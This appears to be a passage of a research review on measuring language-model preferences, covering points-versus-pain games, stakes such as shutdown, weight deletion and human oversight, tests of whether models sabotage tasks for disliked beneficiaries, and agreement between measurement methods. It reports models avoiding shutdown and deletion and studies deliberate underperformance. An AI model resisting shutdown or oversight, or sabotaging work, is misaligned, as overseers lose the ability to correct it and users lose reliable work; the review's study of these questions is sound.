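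The argument holds only if the person's answer determines what happens, the person believes that it will, and the person cares about the outcome. With a model, a researcher can guarantee the first condition by making it do the task it chose. The second is uncertain. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) compares abstract gambles with detailed, realistic decisions, but takes no position on whether models treat either as real, because it is unclear what that would mean. The researcher can't assume the third, because whether the model favours one outcome over another is what the researcher wants to find out.

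Experiments can therefore tie a model's answers to consequences, as they can a person's, but we can't assume the model cares about those consequences. Many studies don't tie answers to consequences at all. Buchanan and Foster, for example, call a one-token choice between investment portfolios a revealed preference, though the model never receives a portfolio. Even in people, real consequences don't guarantee consistent answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers reversed their preferences with real money at stake.

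### Points against pain

*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) describes the first well-known experiment of this kind with language models. The design is adapted from research on animals, some of which will put up with uncomfortable temperatures to reach better food, but only up to a point. Biologists treat such trade-offs as some evidence of pleasure and pain. In the experiment, the model plays a text game in which it picks 1, 2 or 3, receives that many points, and has the goal of maximising them. In one version, picking 3 also brings "a momentary feeling of pain". The prompt gives its intensity either as a number from 1 to 10 or in one of eight phrases, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In another, picking 2 brings pleasure.

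Nine models each answered every prompt 50 times. In a control with no pain or pleasure, every model picked 3 all 50 times. The models were clearly disposed to pursue points, so picking 2 to avoid pain meant giving up points.

| Response to rising pain on the numbered scale | Models |
|---|---|
| Switched from mostly picking 3 to mostly avoiding it | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Command R+ |
| Picked 3 less often, without a clear switch | GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 8B |
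| Did not respond to the intensity | Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, PaLM 2 |

Each extra step of pain multiplied the odds of picking 3 by 0.06 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 0.90, a much smaller drop, for Llama 3.1 8B. The three models in the last row avoided pain at every level. Two of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2, almost always took the points when the alternative was pleasure. Keeling and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness makes models avoid any mention of pain, while training for helpfulness makes them pursue the goal the user has set. If so, the game partly measures which kind of training has the stronger effect.

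Two models may have ranked the phrases on the verbal pain scale differently from the researchers. Command R+ was the only model to show a trade-off in all four versions of the game, but it went back to picking 3 when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus refused to play about three-quarters of the time when the pain was "extremely intense", but rarely refused when it was "excruciating".

Picking 1 in the game suggests that a model hasn't understood it, because 2 avoids the pain just as well and gives a higher reward. Llama 3.1 8B often picked 1 despite its perfect score in the control, so it probably couldn't follow the longer instructions.

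Keeling and colleagues varied the described pain but always kept one point at stake, so their results show how much described pain it takes to outweigh one point. Someone testing a preference edit needs the opposite design, in which the two tasks stay the same and the number of points changes.

### Stakes written for AI systems

The word "pain" may trigger learned associations that have little to do with the model's own dispositions. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) kept the game but replaced pain with consequences that could apply to an AI system: less computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown, or deletion of the model's weights. In a sixth version, picking 2 gave the model free time. They tested eight models at 11 levels of each consequence, including zero, with 50 answers per level.

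In 23 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, the model's choices changed significantly with the consequence's intensity. But Mikaelson and colleagues classed only five combinations as coherent, one with a gradual change and four with a sharp threshold. They found no trade-off in 26 combinations and a weak trade-off in 17.

The figure of five is probably too low. A response counted as coherent only if the share of choices moved in the same direction at every step. With 50 answers per level, chance would often break that rule. If a model's true rate of picking 3 is 90% at two neighbouring levels, the second sample will show a higher rate than the first more than 40% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's response to restricted capabilities went from always picking one option to never picking it, but still counted as weak because the change was uneven.

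The one gradual case was Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to restricted capabilities. But the prompt for that consequence defined its scale from "no shutdown time" to "the longest shutdown imaginable", so the model may have been responding to shutdown rather than to the restrictions.

Deletion produced the clearest switches. Claude Opus 4.1 picked 3 when the chance of deletion was zero and never when it was 10% or more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept picking 3 until the chance reached 50%, so it accepted a 40% chance of deletion for one extra point. That choice is plausible as an answer to a puzzle but would be odd for a system that believed the threat and was disposed to avoid it. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have imposed any of these consequences.

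Mikaelson and colleagues also tested whether models avoid shutdown only because it would stop them from earning more points later. They told the models that the game was in its final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices barely changed, and GPT-4o became more sensitive to oversight, although it should have become less sensitive if the explanation were right. GPT-5's response to restricted capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which they read as partial support for the explanation. But the slope only moved from −0.20 to −0.16, and they had collected a fifth as many answers as in the original test. With a sample that small, even the original slope would probably have fallen just short of significance.

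### Coins that buy nothing

In all these games the model answers with a single digit. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, instead had models act on their preferences by moving around a virtual environment. They first asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, in three wordings and 100 times each. They then built the environment with four rooms, each containing 20 letters to read and answer. One room's letters covered the topics that the model had raised most often. The other rooms held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model.

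Each model toured the rooms and then explored freely in ten sessions. In ten more, it had a budget of 200 coins, and entering the favourite room cost 20 and the criticism room 2. In a final ten, the model instead earned 2 coins for entering the favourite room and 20 for entering the criticism room. The table shows the average share of letters that came from the favourite room. An even spread would give 25%.

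| Model | Free exploration | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26% | 27% | 19% |

Opus 4 seems to have kept some of its preference when acting on it meant giving something up, while Sonnet 4 lost nearly all of its preference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed little preference in its choices even when it didn't have to give anything up, although it readily named the topics it preferred.

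Paying the entry fees was probably not a sacrifice for the models, though, because the coins had no other use. Tagliabue and Dung concede that they gave the models no reason to save or spend them. Opus 4 finished with an average of 154 of its 200 coins in the eight sessions with a recorded balance. The fees also started only after the model had read four letters. If the totals cover whole sessions, as they seem to, the model read roughly a quarter to a third of the letters before any fee applied.

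The sessions with rewards are more informative, because some models clearly pursued the coins. Claude 3.7 Sonnet collected an average of 1,150 coins per session, largely by walking in and out of the criticism room. Sonnet 4 read an average of 4.6 letters in that room and 2.5 in its favourite room, while Opus 4 read 3.3 and 3.6 respectively. But a model could collect coins without reading anything, so it didn't have to choose between the coins and its favourite letters. In two sessions, Opus 4 collected coins this way before going to read elsewhere.

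### Doing the chosen task

Wang and colleagues required 20 models to pick one of two tasks on the first line of an answer and then perform the task they picked.

In the first experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 20 words or 40. Three kinds of task were tedious and three were creative, and each model made 900 choices. A model that avoided long answers in general would pick the shorter version of both kinds of task, so Wang and colleagues compared tedious and creative tasks that required the same amount of output. Models were usually more inclined to shorten the tedious ones. This gap tended to be larger in more capable models. Its correlation with general capability was .83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and .58 among the nine that never do, though the second figure was not statistically significant.

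In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, across 900 pairs. Nearly all models favoured questions written to elicit the kind of text they produce when left to write freely. The most popular type of question would typically beat the least popular about 97% of the time. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. The third experiment used 720 pairs of professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of realistic office work. To save money, the researchers cut these answers off at 300 tokens, but the models could not have known this when they chose.

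Making models do the tasks they choose is an improvement on hypothetical scenarios. But in the second and third experiments, a model that picked one task lost only the chance to do the other, so these choices can't show whether a preference would hold when it conflicts with something else the model pursues. The first experiment comes closer to testing this, because a model that picked the longer creative task had to produce about twice as much text.

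Some familiar method effects also remained when models had to do the task. On the question pairs, six of the 20 models favoured one position so strongly that they would choose it at least 76% of the time between two equally attractive questions. Wang and colleagues removed this bias from their scores statistically. But a model that has learned to answer A-or-B questions in a certain way could do the same in any experiment that begins with such a choice, even if it then has to do the task. None of the three experiments includes a version without the work, so they don't show how much the work changed the choices.

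### When acting on a preference means doing worse

The third kind of cost depends on a goal the model already has from training. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether five frontier models help some beneficiaries more than others, using 72 entities that a user might donate to. They did not name the models or the entities.

The researchers first measured preferences in two ways. Each model compared all 2,556 pairs of entities five times, and separately ranked 36 of the entities. The two resulting orders correlated between .91 and .92 in every model. When asked for alphabetical order instead, the models produced it almost perfectly, and it was almost unrelated to their order of preference. The researchers then looked for the same preferences in the models' behaviour, without telling the models to act on them.

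| Behaviour | What acting on the preference would cost | Correlation with the preference, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities should get $1,000 | Nothing | .94 to .98 |
| Advising a user how to divide $100,000 | Nothing | .80 to .91 |
| Refusing to advise when less-preferred entities are involved | Some helpfulness | .57 to .83 |
| Answering reading questions correctly when a preferred entity benefits | Correct answers | .64, .55, .15, −.10 and −.24 |

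The high correlations with donation advice are weaker evidence of preference than they seem. The preference question asked which entity had "the most positive impact on the world", not which one the model preferred, and the ranking prompt asked which was "best for the world overall". A user who wants to know where to donate is asking nearly the same thing. The models may therefore have given the same judgement twice, which would show consistency but not a disposition to favour any entity.

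Slama and colleagues measured refusals by counting the attempts needed to get a valid answer, up to 100. All five models refused more often when an entity ranked low, and most often when both did. Refusing makes a model somewhat less helpful, but developers also train models to stay out of controversies, and the less-preferred entities may have been more controversial. The reasons models gave fit this explanation. In three models, neutrality was the reason given for 27% to 30% of refusals involving the least-preferred quarter of entities, but only 1% to 2% of those involving the most-preferred quarter.

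The reading questions came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The user claimed to be in a competition and promised to donate the $1,000 prize to a particular entity. The model could disadvantage an entity it ranked low only by answering incorrectly. Two models were slightly more accurate when a preferred entity stood to gain. In the model with the strongest correlation, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least-preferred entity to 89.5% for the most-preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. Another model tended to be less accurate when a preferred entity stood to gain, and this effect was statistically significant on a second set of questions. Slama and colleagues had decided in advance that an effect in two of the five models would count as weak evidence.

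Finally, they gave the models 53 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 16 security challenges from Cybench. This time they used only each model's five most-preferred and five least-preferred entities, and ran each combination five times. They found no significant differences. They warn that the experiment could not detect small effects, and a rough calculation supports this. If models succeed half the time and every run is independent, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points for GAIA and 7 for Cybench, while the largest effect on the reading questions was under one point.

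Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results. Training for helpfulness may outweigh the preferences, or the preferences may be learned associations that have little influence on behaviour. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it tested only one sacrifice, and a large one. A model that won't sabotage the work it does for an entity it dislikes might still make a smaller sacrifice.

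Zhou and Ackerman's experiment on incentives is easier to interpret, because they checked that the behaviour could change. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund some outcome if they won. Judges who did not know the outcome preferred the work written for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. When the prompt urged the model to do its best, however, judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, with a clear effect in 25 of the 28. The models could evidently write better and the judges could tell, which has to be shown for a null result to be convincing. It isn't obvious that a model gives anything up by making more effort, so the experiment tested motivation more than sacrifice.

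### Is a described cost just more text?

A sceptic can object that nothing in the pain game hurts, and that the model is completing a short story about a player who faces a painful choice as a sensible person would. Keeling and colleagues take seriously a version of this objection in which the model represents how strongly pain motivates people and uses this to imitate them, without being motivated by the representation itself. Such imitation could produce a smooth trade-off at every level of pain.

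A cost isn't disqualified just because it reaches the model as text, since users' requests and real tasks do too. Models also don't ignore the consequences described to them. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), two models faced the same dilemmas with and without a description of what would follow, and their decisions changed 16% and 12% of the time, though some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Zhou and Ackerman found a clearer effect when the sponsor's money would go to a harmful cause. Judges preferred the model's work in that condition over its work with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time. But the sceptic can accept all this, since a model that was only imitating would also respond to what the text describes.

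A model makes a sacrifice when it gives up something it is disposed to pursue, whether or not the loss hurts. A control can establish that disposition. In Keeling and colleagues' control, every model picked the most points every time, so the points did influence their choices. In a test of an edit, the edited model and the control checkpoint read the same story, so any habit of imitation they share largely cancels out when their choices are compared. If the edited model gives up more points than the control checkpoint to convert temperatures, the edit has changed something.

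A model's reply in a game with stipulated points does not show that a change in its preferences extends beyond the game. The edit might have changed how the model plays characters, or how it answers any question that asks for a single symbol. Such a game is therefore similar to pairwise choice, and is weaker evidence than a loss the researcher can observe in the model's work.

A penalty applied directly to the model's activations, rather than described in words, still needs the usual checks on the format. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) repeats an experiment in which researchers added a direction associated with pain while the model chose between two buttons. One promised relief but deleted files, and the other did nothing. In one set-up, the model deleted the files in 67.3% of trials when the prompt described the relief button first, but in only 9.4% when it came second. With a sham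 direction, it never deleted them. The steering had an effect, but much of it was a shift towards the first option.

### What a costly choice needs

A researcher might train a model on A-or-B questions to prefer converting temperatures over writing metaphors, then use choices that require giving up points as a held-out method. The researcher should first check that the model tries to earn points. When both options are the same task, the edited model and the control checkpoint should both nearly always choose the one with more points.

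The researcher should then vary the price, starting from zero. Let $c$ be the number of extra points for writing metaphors. The choice formula from pairwise comparisons becomes

$$P(\text{temperatures})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-bc)/\tau}},$$

where $b$ is how much the model favours each extra point, and $d$ and $\tau$ are still its preference for temperatures and the randomness of its answers. The model picks each task equally often when $c=d/b$, which gives the strength of the preference in points. Because $\tau$ is not part of this price, varying the points can separate a stronger preference from more decisive answers, as these hypothetical figures show.

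| Model | Picks temperatures at equal pay | Price at which choices split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Control checkpoint | 60% | 2 points |
| Edit that makes answers five times as decisive | 88% | 2 points |
| Edit that makes the preference five times as strong | 88% | 10 points |

An edit that halved the model's interest in points would also double the number of points it would give up to satisfy a preference. The researcher can detect this by measuring the same number for some preferences the edit did not target, since it would double for those too. A few choices should require giving up so few points that even a weak preference would show. Otherwise the result may look like the one for reading questions, where nobody can tell a weak preference from none.

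The model should have to do the task it picks, should receive the points it was promised, and should have no way to collect them without doing the work. If the points can be used later in the session, the model has a reason to keep them, which it did not have with the coins in the virtual environment.

The model should also show its choice by acting, such as by opening one of two files and starting the work inside. If it answered with a letter or digit instead, the method would be too similar to the training format, whatever the stakes. The order of the files should still vary, and the instructions shouldn't repeat the wording of the preference question.

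Before concluding that an edit had no effect on choices that lose the model points, the researcher should show that the test can detect such an effect. A simple way is to tell the control checkpoint to favour temperatures even if it loses some points, and check that it gives up more points than it did without the instruction. If it doesn't, it may not have understood the game, and finding no shift in the edited model would be uninformative.

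## How far the methods agree in unedited models

To interpret the effect of an edit, a researcher needs to know how well the methods agree in the unedited model. If an edited model chooses converting temperatures more often in pairwise comparisons but its ratings don't change, the edit may be format-bound. But if choices and ratings were already unrelated before the edit, there was little reason to expect them to move together, so the unchanged ratings are weaker evidence of this.

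In several studies from 2026, agreement between the methods ranges from almost none to a fair amount. Much of the difference comes from what each study correlated.

### Generalisability theory

Generalisability theory estimates how much a score depends on the conditions of measurement. It treats each score as one draw from all the scores that equally acceptable conditions would have produced. Facets are the conditions that vary, such as the wording of a question.

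Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains the theory with simulated data. Three language models rate how appropriate 120 written requests are, using four wordings of the instructions and five runs of each combination. A generalisability study splits the variance in the ratings among its sources:

- Real differences between the requests account for 1.089.
- Disagreement between wordings about which requests are better accounts for 0.052, and disagreement between models for 0.154.
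- Disagreement specific to particular pairs of wording and model accounts for 0.072.
- Variation from run to run accounts for 0.108.

(Some wordings and models are also harsher than others, but that doesn't affect the order of the requests.) The generalisability coefficient is the share of variance that comes from the requests. For one wording, one model and one run, it is

$$\frac{1.089}{1.089+0.052+0.154+0.072+0.108}\approx .74.$$

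A researcher who only repeated the same prompt with the same model would get a much better figure. The disagreements between wordings and between models never show up in that check, so they count as signal:

$$\frac{1.089+0.052+0.154+0.072}{1.089+0.052+0.154+0.072+0.108}\approx .93.$$

The data are the same in both cases, and only the definition of error differs.

A decision study then uses the same components to predict how dependable the scores would be under other designs. Five runs of one combination would raise the coefficient from .74 to .78, while four ratings spread over two wordings and two models would raise it to .88.

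A high coefficient still doesn't show that the scores measure the right thing. Kishore simulated models whose ratings were all biased towards longer requests. Because the models shared this bias, it appeared in the analysis as a real difference between requests.

### Hung's five methods

Hung applied this theory to preferences, treating the language models as subjects instead of raters. Hung measured eight models' preferences about 15 outcomes, using five methods (which Hung calls instruments) five times each. The outcomes included shutdown, losing memory between conversations, human oversight, repetitive work and free time.

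| Method | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks one of two described outcomes, in Mazeika and colleagues' wording | Fitted utility |
| Self-prediction | Predicts a choice it is about to make | Fitted utility |
| Numerical ramp | Plays for points while an outcome attached to one option grows in numbered steps | Level at which it stops taking the points |
| Verbal ramp | Plays the same kind of game, with the steps described in words | Level at which it stops taking the points |
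| Exchange rate | States how much of one outcome is worth how much of another | Logarithm of the rate |

The scores are in different units, so Hung standardised them separately for each model and method. This removes overall differences between models or methods and leaves only the pattern across outcomes.

The analysis needs a score in every cell, and three models had gaps. Hung dropped Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes, a model built on Llama's weights. The remaining five were GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. These are their variance components:

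| Source | Variance | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.1883 | Outcomes that score high or low whatever the model and method |
| Model by outcome | 0.0279 | What a particular model favours more than other models do, by every method |
| Method by outcome | 0.3124 | Outcomes that one method scores higher than another, for every model |
| Model by method by outcome | 0.1963 | What a particular model favours only when asked in a particular way |
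| Repeats | 0.3279 | Differences between repeated measurements |

The figure of 87.6% comes from the two components that distinguish one model from another, leaving out the noise:

$$\frac{0.1963}{0.1963+0.0279}\approx .876$$

Some of this could arise by chance, so Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model had one preference profile and all five methods measured it. The share averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%, though it would have been higher if the simulated profiles had been more alike. In the real data, the share stayed between 78% and 93% when Hung left out any one model or method.

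The remaining 12.4% means that if we removed all the noise and picked two methods at random from a pool like these five, their measurements of how each model differs from the others would correlate only about .12.

### Would it take 38 methods?

Averaging over several methods helps, because their disagreements partly cancel. With $n$ methods and five repeats, the generalisability coefficient is

$$G=\frac{0.0279}{0.0279+\dfrac{0.1963}{n}+\dfrac{0.3279}{5n}}.$$

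For the five methods in the study this gives .348. In other words, a new set of five methods would reproduce about a third of the variance in the measured differences between models' profiles. With one method and one repeat the coefficient is .051. Setting $G$ to .80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, and solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{.80}{.20}\times\frac{0.1963+0.3279/5}{0.0279}\approx 37.5,$$

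which rounds up to 38. More repeats would not help much. Even with unlimited repeats, the repeat term disappears but $n$ is still about 28.

The estimate of 38 methods is imprecise because it depends heavily on 0.0279, a small component estimated from five models. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the coefficient of .348 runs from about .03 to .58, so the number of methods needed could be anywhere from about 15 to several hundred. The projection also assumes that new methods would resemble a random draw from the same pool as the old ones, so a researcher who chose methods well might need fewer.

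There is also a question about what the coefficient describes. Hung presents .348 as a figure for the ranking that a model gives the 15 outcomes. But the calculation counts only the ways in which one model's ranking departs from the others', and leaves out everything the rankings share. For one model's whole ranking, the outcome component belongs with the signal, and the method-by-outcome component belongs with the error:

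$$\frac{0.1883+0.0279}{0.1883+0.0279+\dfrac{0.3124+0.1963}{5}+\dfrac{0.3279}{25}}\approx .65$$

By this measure, reaching .80 would take about 11 methods. The lower coefficient is the right one for judging whether Gemini objects to shutdown more than GPT does, and the higher one for judging which outcomes Gemini favours. Even the higher one, .65, is modest for an average over five methods.

### Which methods agreed, and about what

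The five methods fell into groups. In scores averaged over all eight models, forced choice and self-prediction correlated .99 across the outcomes, so they were nearly duplicates. The numerical and verbal ramps correlated .86 with each other. But forced choice correlated only .01 with the numerical ramp and −.29 with the verbal ramp.

These low correlations are imprecise because they are based on 15 outcomes. The 95% confidence interval for .01 runs from about −.50 to .52, so the relationship could still be moderate, but not very strong.

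Two of the ten correlations were negative, possibly because of a mistake. Hung had oriented every score so that a higher number meant more willingness to accept the outcome, and had predicted that all the correlations would be positive. Both negative correlations involved the verbal ramp. Keeling and colleagues' verbal scale covers only unpleasant outcomes, so Hung had to write the wording for pleasant ones. Hung concedes that an error in the direction of that wording could have produced the negative values.

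A complete reversal seems unlikely, though, because the true correlation between the ramps would then be −.86 rather than .86. An error that affected only the pleasant outcomes is more plausible. Neither would explain the correlation of .01 between forced choice and the numerical ramp, which doesn't involve the verbal ramp.

Hung also analysed each outcome separately to see whether the methods agreed on which models favour it most. Only three of the 15 outcomes had a coefficient above .70.

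| Outcome | Variance between models | Variance from model and method combined | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 0.154 | 0.047 | .894 |
| Criticism | 0.048 | 0.023 | .769 |
| Properties of a successor model | 0.155 | 0.195 | .746 |
| Parallel instances | 0.005 | 0.029 | .255 |
| Weight deletion | 0.000 | 0.683 | .000 |

The methods agreed most on human oversight, but this was the highest of 15 results, and the estimate is based on five models. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly .60 to .99.

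A coefficient can be low because the methods disagree or because the models hardly differ. For weight deletion, the methods disagreed strongly about which models minded it most. For running as several instances in parallel, they disagreed less than they did about human oversight (0.029 against 0.047), but the coefficient is low because the five models hardly differed. A preference that every model shared equally would score zero, however well the methods measured it. Compute reduction, exiting a distressing conversation and memory between conversations also scored zero, and Hung rightly warns that this does not show that models are indifferent to them.

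The three missing models are a more serious limitation, because they were not missing at random. Claude refused 18.4% of the questions and gave a usable answer to 63.3%. When asked for exchange rates, it answered zero on every item that could be scored, so there was no ranking to analyse. Hermes often ran out of space before finishing. The 87.6% therefore describes the five models that were most willing and able to answer in the required format. Including the missing models would probably have lowered agreement, because they treat some formats so differently, but the study can't show that.

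Hung also had no behavioural method. The plan included an environment in which acting on a preference would bring a penalty or a reward, but Hung didn't build it in the time available. The ramps only describe drawbacks, and the model answers in text. So we can't tell from the study whether choices that require real work would agree with forced choices, with the ramps or with neither.

### Ratings, choices and free text on the same situations

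Hung's methods differ in many ways at once. A ramp and a forced choice about shutdown use different words, rivals and scales. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) kept more of the content constant. They gave 5,144 situations to 35 configurations of open-weight models, including chat models and base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The situations came from four existing collections of everyday problems, moral dilemmas and conflicts involving AI systems.

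Each model responded to each situation in three ways. It rated the possible responses one at a time by how much each resembled its own thoughts, using six phrases from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". It chose between pairs of responses, shown in both orders. It also wrote a short answer without seeing the options.

Comparing ratings with choices is simplest because it requires no interpretation of text. In the ten configurations that met all the researchers' conditions, the model typically chose the response it had rated higher 73% of the time, counting a tied rating as half, compared with 50% expected by chance. Seven other configurations also scored above chance in all four collections but failed at least one condition, and the remaining 18 lacked usable answers.

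To bring in free text, Chetvergov and colleagues converted every response into a profile over ten basic values, such as security, benevolence and power, from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. They could then rank the values for each model and method. These are the median rank correlations in the 17 configurations with complete data:

| Methods | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | .73 |
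| Choices and free answers | .50 |
| Ratings and free answers | .43 |

Ratings and choices are more likely to agree with each other than with the free answers, because both are judgements of the same prewritten responses. If a model rates a response highly and then chooses it, the same text contributes the same values to both profiles, whereas the free answers contain new text. Each correlation covers only ten values, so the estimate for any single model is rough. A correlation of .43, for example, would have a 95% confidence interval of about −.27 to .83.

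Agreement with free text was weaker still for single situations. The values in a model's free answer were only slightly more similar to those in the responses it had rated highly than to those from a randomly chosen situation. The median gain in similarity was .07, on a measure where identical profiles score 1. A 40-question survey of values, which did not use the same situations, had almost no relation to the free answers (.037).

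For example, in a situation about a divorce, GLM-4.7-Flash gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and building a support network. When it had to choose between responses, a different one won every comparison. When it wrote its own answer, it recommended getting a divorce lawyer, making a plan and gathering resources. All of this is sensible advice, and it's not obvious that the model's values changed between the three tasks.

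Chetvergov and colleagues decline to claim that a model has one profile across the three methods. Before analysing the results, they had required each configuration to have valid scores for at least 80% of the material in every collection. Their main scoring program found no values in almost half of the free answers, so no configuration met this requirement. Other programs found values in about 97% of answers, but often different ones. One matched the main program's top value only 31% of the time. Three people who labelled 200 of the answers agreed with one another only moderately.

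This is a good reason for caution, but it is more a failure to measure agreement than evidence of disagreement. Some of the gap between .73 and .43 may be caused by the scoring programs.

Another comparison doesn't use those programs. The researchers later showed each model its own free answer beside each prewritten response and asked it to choose. They scored each pair 1 if the model chose its own answer in both orders, −1 if it chose the prewritten response in both, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. All 17 configurations with adequate data favoured their own answers, with a median score of .79. By this measure, free text and choice agree rather well. But a model might choose its own answer because the wording is more familiar or because the answer fits the situation better, so the result doesn't show that a particular value lies behind both.

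### Two questions about happiness

*AI Wellbeing* (2026), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, found intermediate agreement between two methods of measuring what its researchers call functional wellbeing, a term that leaves open whether models are conscious. The researchers put transcripts of conversations into a model's context as though the model had taken part in them. In one method, they showed the model two conversations and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". In the other, they showed it one conversation and asked how happy it had felt, from 1 to 7.

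*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reports an average correlation of .47 between the two methods across 42 models. Agreement was higher in larger models, which could mean that they have more definite preferences or that they answer both questions with less noise. If each method had a reliability of .70, for example, random error alone would reduce a true correlation of .67 to .47.

The agreement also does not show why the two methods agree. Williams points out that a model could give coherent answers about happiness because it has preferences, because it holds beliefs about which experiences are good, or because it is playing a character. For example, a model could give similar answers to both questions by working out how a cheerful assistant ought to feel about being insulted. This matters less for testing an edit than for Williams's question about pleasure and pain, but .47 is still agreement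 between two self-reports, neither of which requires the model to act.

### Allowing the model not to choose

Agreement between methods can also change a great deal even when the model stays the same. *Mind the Gap* compares the values that 24 models endorse in the abstract with those that their choices favour. To measure stated preferences, the researchers asked which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should take priority, for every pair of 16 values. To measure revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which certain values supported each action, and counted the chosen action as a win for its values. Each method produced a ranking of the 16 values for each model.

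The researchers then varied whether the model could answer "equal" or "depends". They left such answers out of the rankings.

| Where the model could give a neutral answer | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varied widely between models, about .2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Abstract questions only | Higher across models, about .7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Abstract questions and dilemmas | Near zero or negative for many models |

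The rise makes sense because forcing an answer adds noise to a model's stated ranking when the model has no clear preference between privacy and truthfulness. Letting it opt out removes the weakest comparisons, so the remaining ranking better predicts its choices in the dilemmas.

The correlation probably fell because many models gave neutral answers to most of the dilemmas, so their revealed rankings depended on the few that were left. The Mistral 3 8B models gave neutral answers nearly every time. A correlation near zero in this condition is therefore poor evidence that a model acts against its stated values, since too few choices may have remained to rank 16 values.

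Whether the methods agreed more closely in more capable models also depended on how neutral answers were treated. When only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers, agreement rose with capability (a rank correlation of .58 across 16 models). When every question forced a choice, the correlation was −.20 and not statistically significant.

*Mind the Gap* also reports a test of whether prompting could close the gap. The researchers gave each model its own stated ranking in a system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation), told it to follow that order strictly when values conflicted, and repeated the dilemmas. A few small models came somewhat closer to their stated rankings, but many others moved further away, including all the Claude models tested. In earlier work that the researchers cite, similar prompts improved alignment by about 23% with three values but only about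 4% with six, so the 16 values used here may be too many for this kind of prompt to work.

The scoring may also have hidden some obedience to the prompt's ranking. Several values often support the same action, so a model that chose an action to protect the top value would also give a win to any low-ranked value that supported it. Even perfect obedience might therefore produce a ranking quite unlike the one in the prompt. The result shows only that the prompt's list of values didn't reliably carry over to this measure of behaviour, not that the models ignored the list.

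### Why the figures differ so much

| Study | Methods | What the correlation runs across | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hung | Any two of the five methods | Outcomes, counting only what sets a model apart | About .12 with noise removed |
| Hung | Any two of the five methods | Outcomes, counting the model's whole ranking | About .30 with noise removed |
| Chetvergov and colleagues | Ratings and choices | Ten values within each model | .73 |
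| Chetvergov and colleagues | Ratings and free answers | Ten values within each model | .43 |
| Center for AI Safety | Ratings and retrospective choices | Conversations, averaged over 42 models | .47 |
| *Mind the Gap* | Abstract priorities and dilemmas | 16 values within each model | About .2 or .7 for one large model |

The two rows for Hung come from the same data. (The .30 follows from the published components in the same way as the .12.) Tendencies that models share raise the second figure but not the first. For example, most chatbots learn to favour kindness over power, and any two sensible methods will detect this. The correlations in the other studies reflect these shared tendencies, so we can't compare them directly with Hung's 87.6%.

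Hung's five models were also much alike. Their profiles, averaged over methods, correlated with one another at .62 to .95. When subjects differ little, small disagreements between methods make up a large part of the variation in scores.

The methods do agree when a researcher deliberately creates large differences. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) reports a multitrait-multimethod analysis of models instructed to play 75 characters. It covers six personality traits and three methods, one of which uses open-ended answers. Different methods agreed about the same trait with an average correlation of .73. The correlation was significantly above zero in 99% of the tests, and 68% also met Campbell and Fiske's second and third criteria. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every time, while creative imagination and intellectual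 curiosity were much harder to tell apart from other traits.

Some pairs of methods are also more alike than others. Rating a response and choosing it are similar judgements of the same text. Choosing between two descriptions of shutdown and deciding how many points to give up to avoid shutdown are much less alike, and the agreement in Hung's data is lower. It's reasonable to expect high agreement between similar methods, and so to treat it as weak evidence.

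I would therefore not average these figures into one estimate of how well methods agree.

### Agreement about a change

None of these studies measured a preference before and after an edit. Methods that disagree about the level of a preference could still agree about how much it changed, because stable differences between methods cancel when the earlier score is subtracted from the later one. In Hung's data, those stable differences account for most of the disagreement.

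We can use the published components to see how much this could matter. Suppose an edit changes a model's preferences among the 15 outcomes by varying amounts, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on Hung's scale. Suppose too that two methods are equally sensitive to the change, that the edit leaves their stable differences alone, and that the researcher scores both checkpoints on the control's scale. The expected correlations between the two methods are then:

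| | 5 repeats | 25 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Levels in the unedited model | .27 | .29 |
| Shifts after the edit | .66 | .91 |

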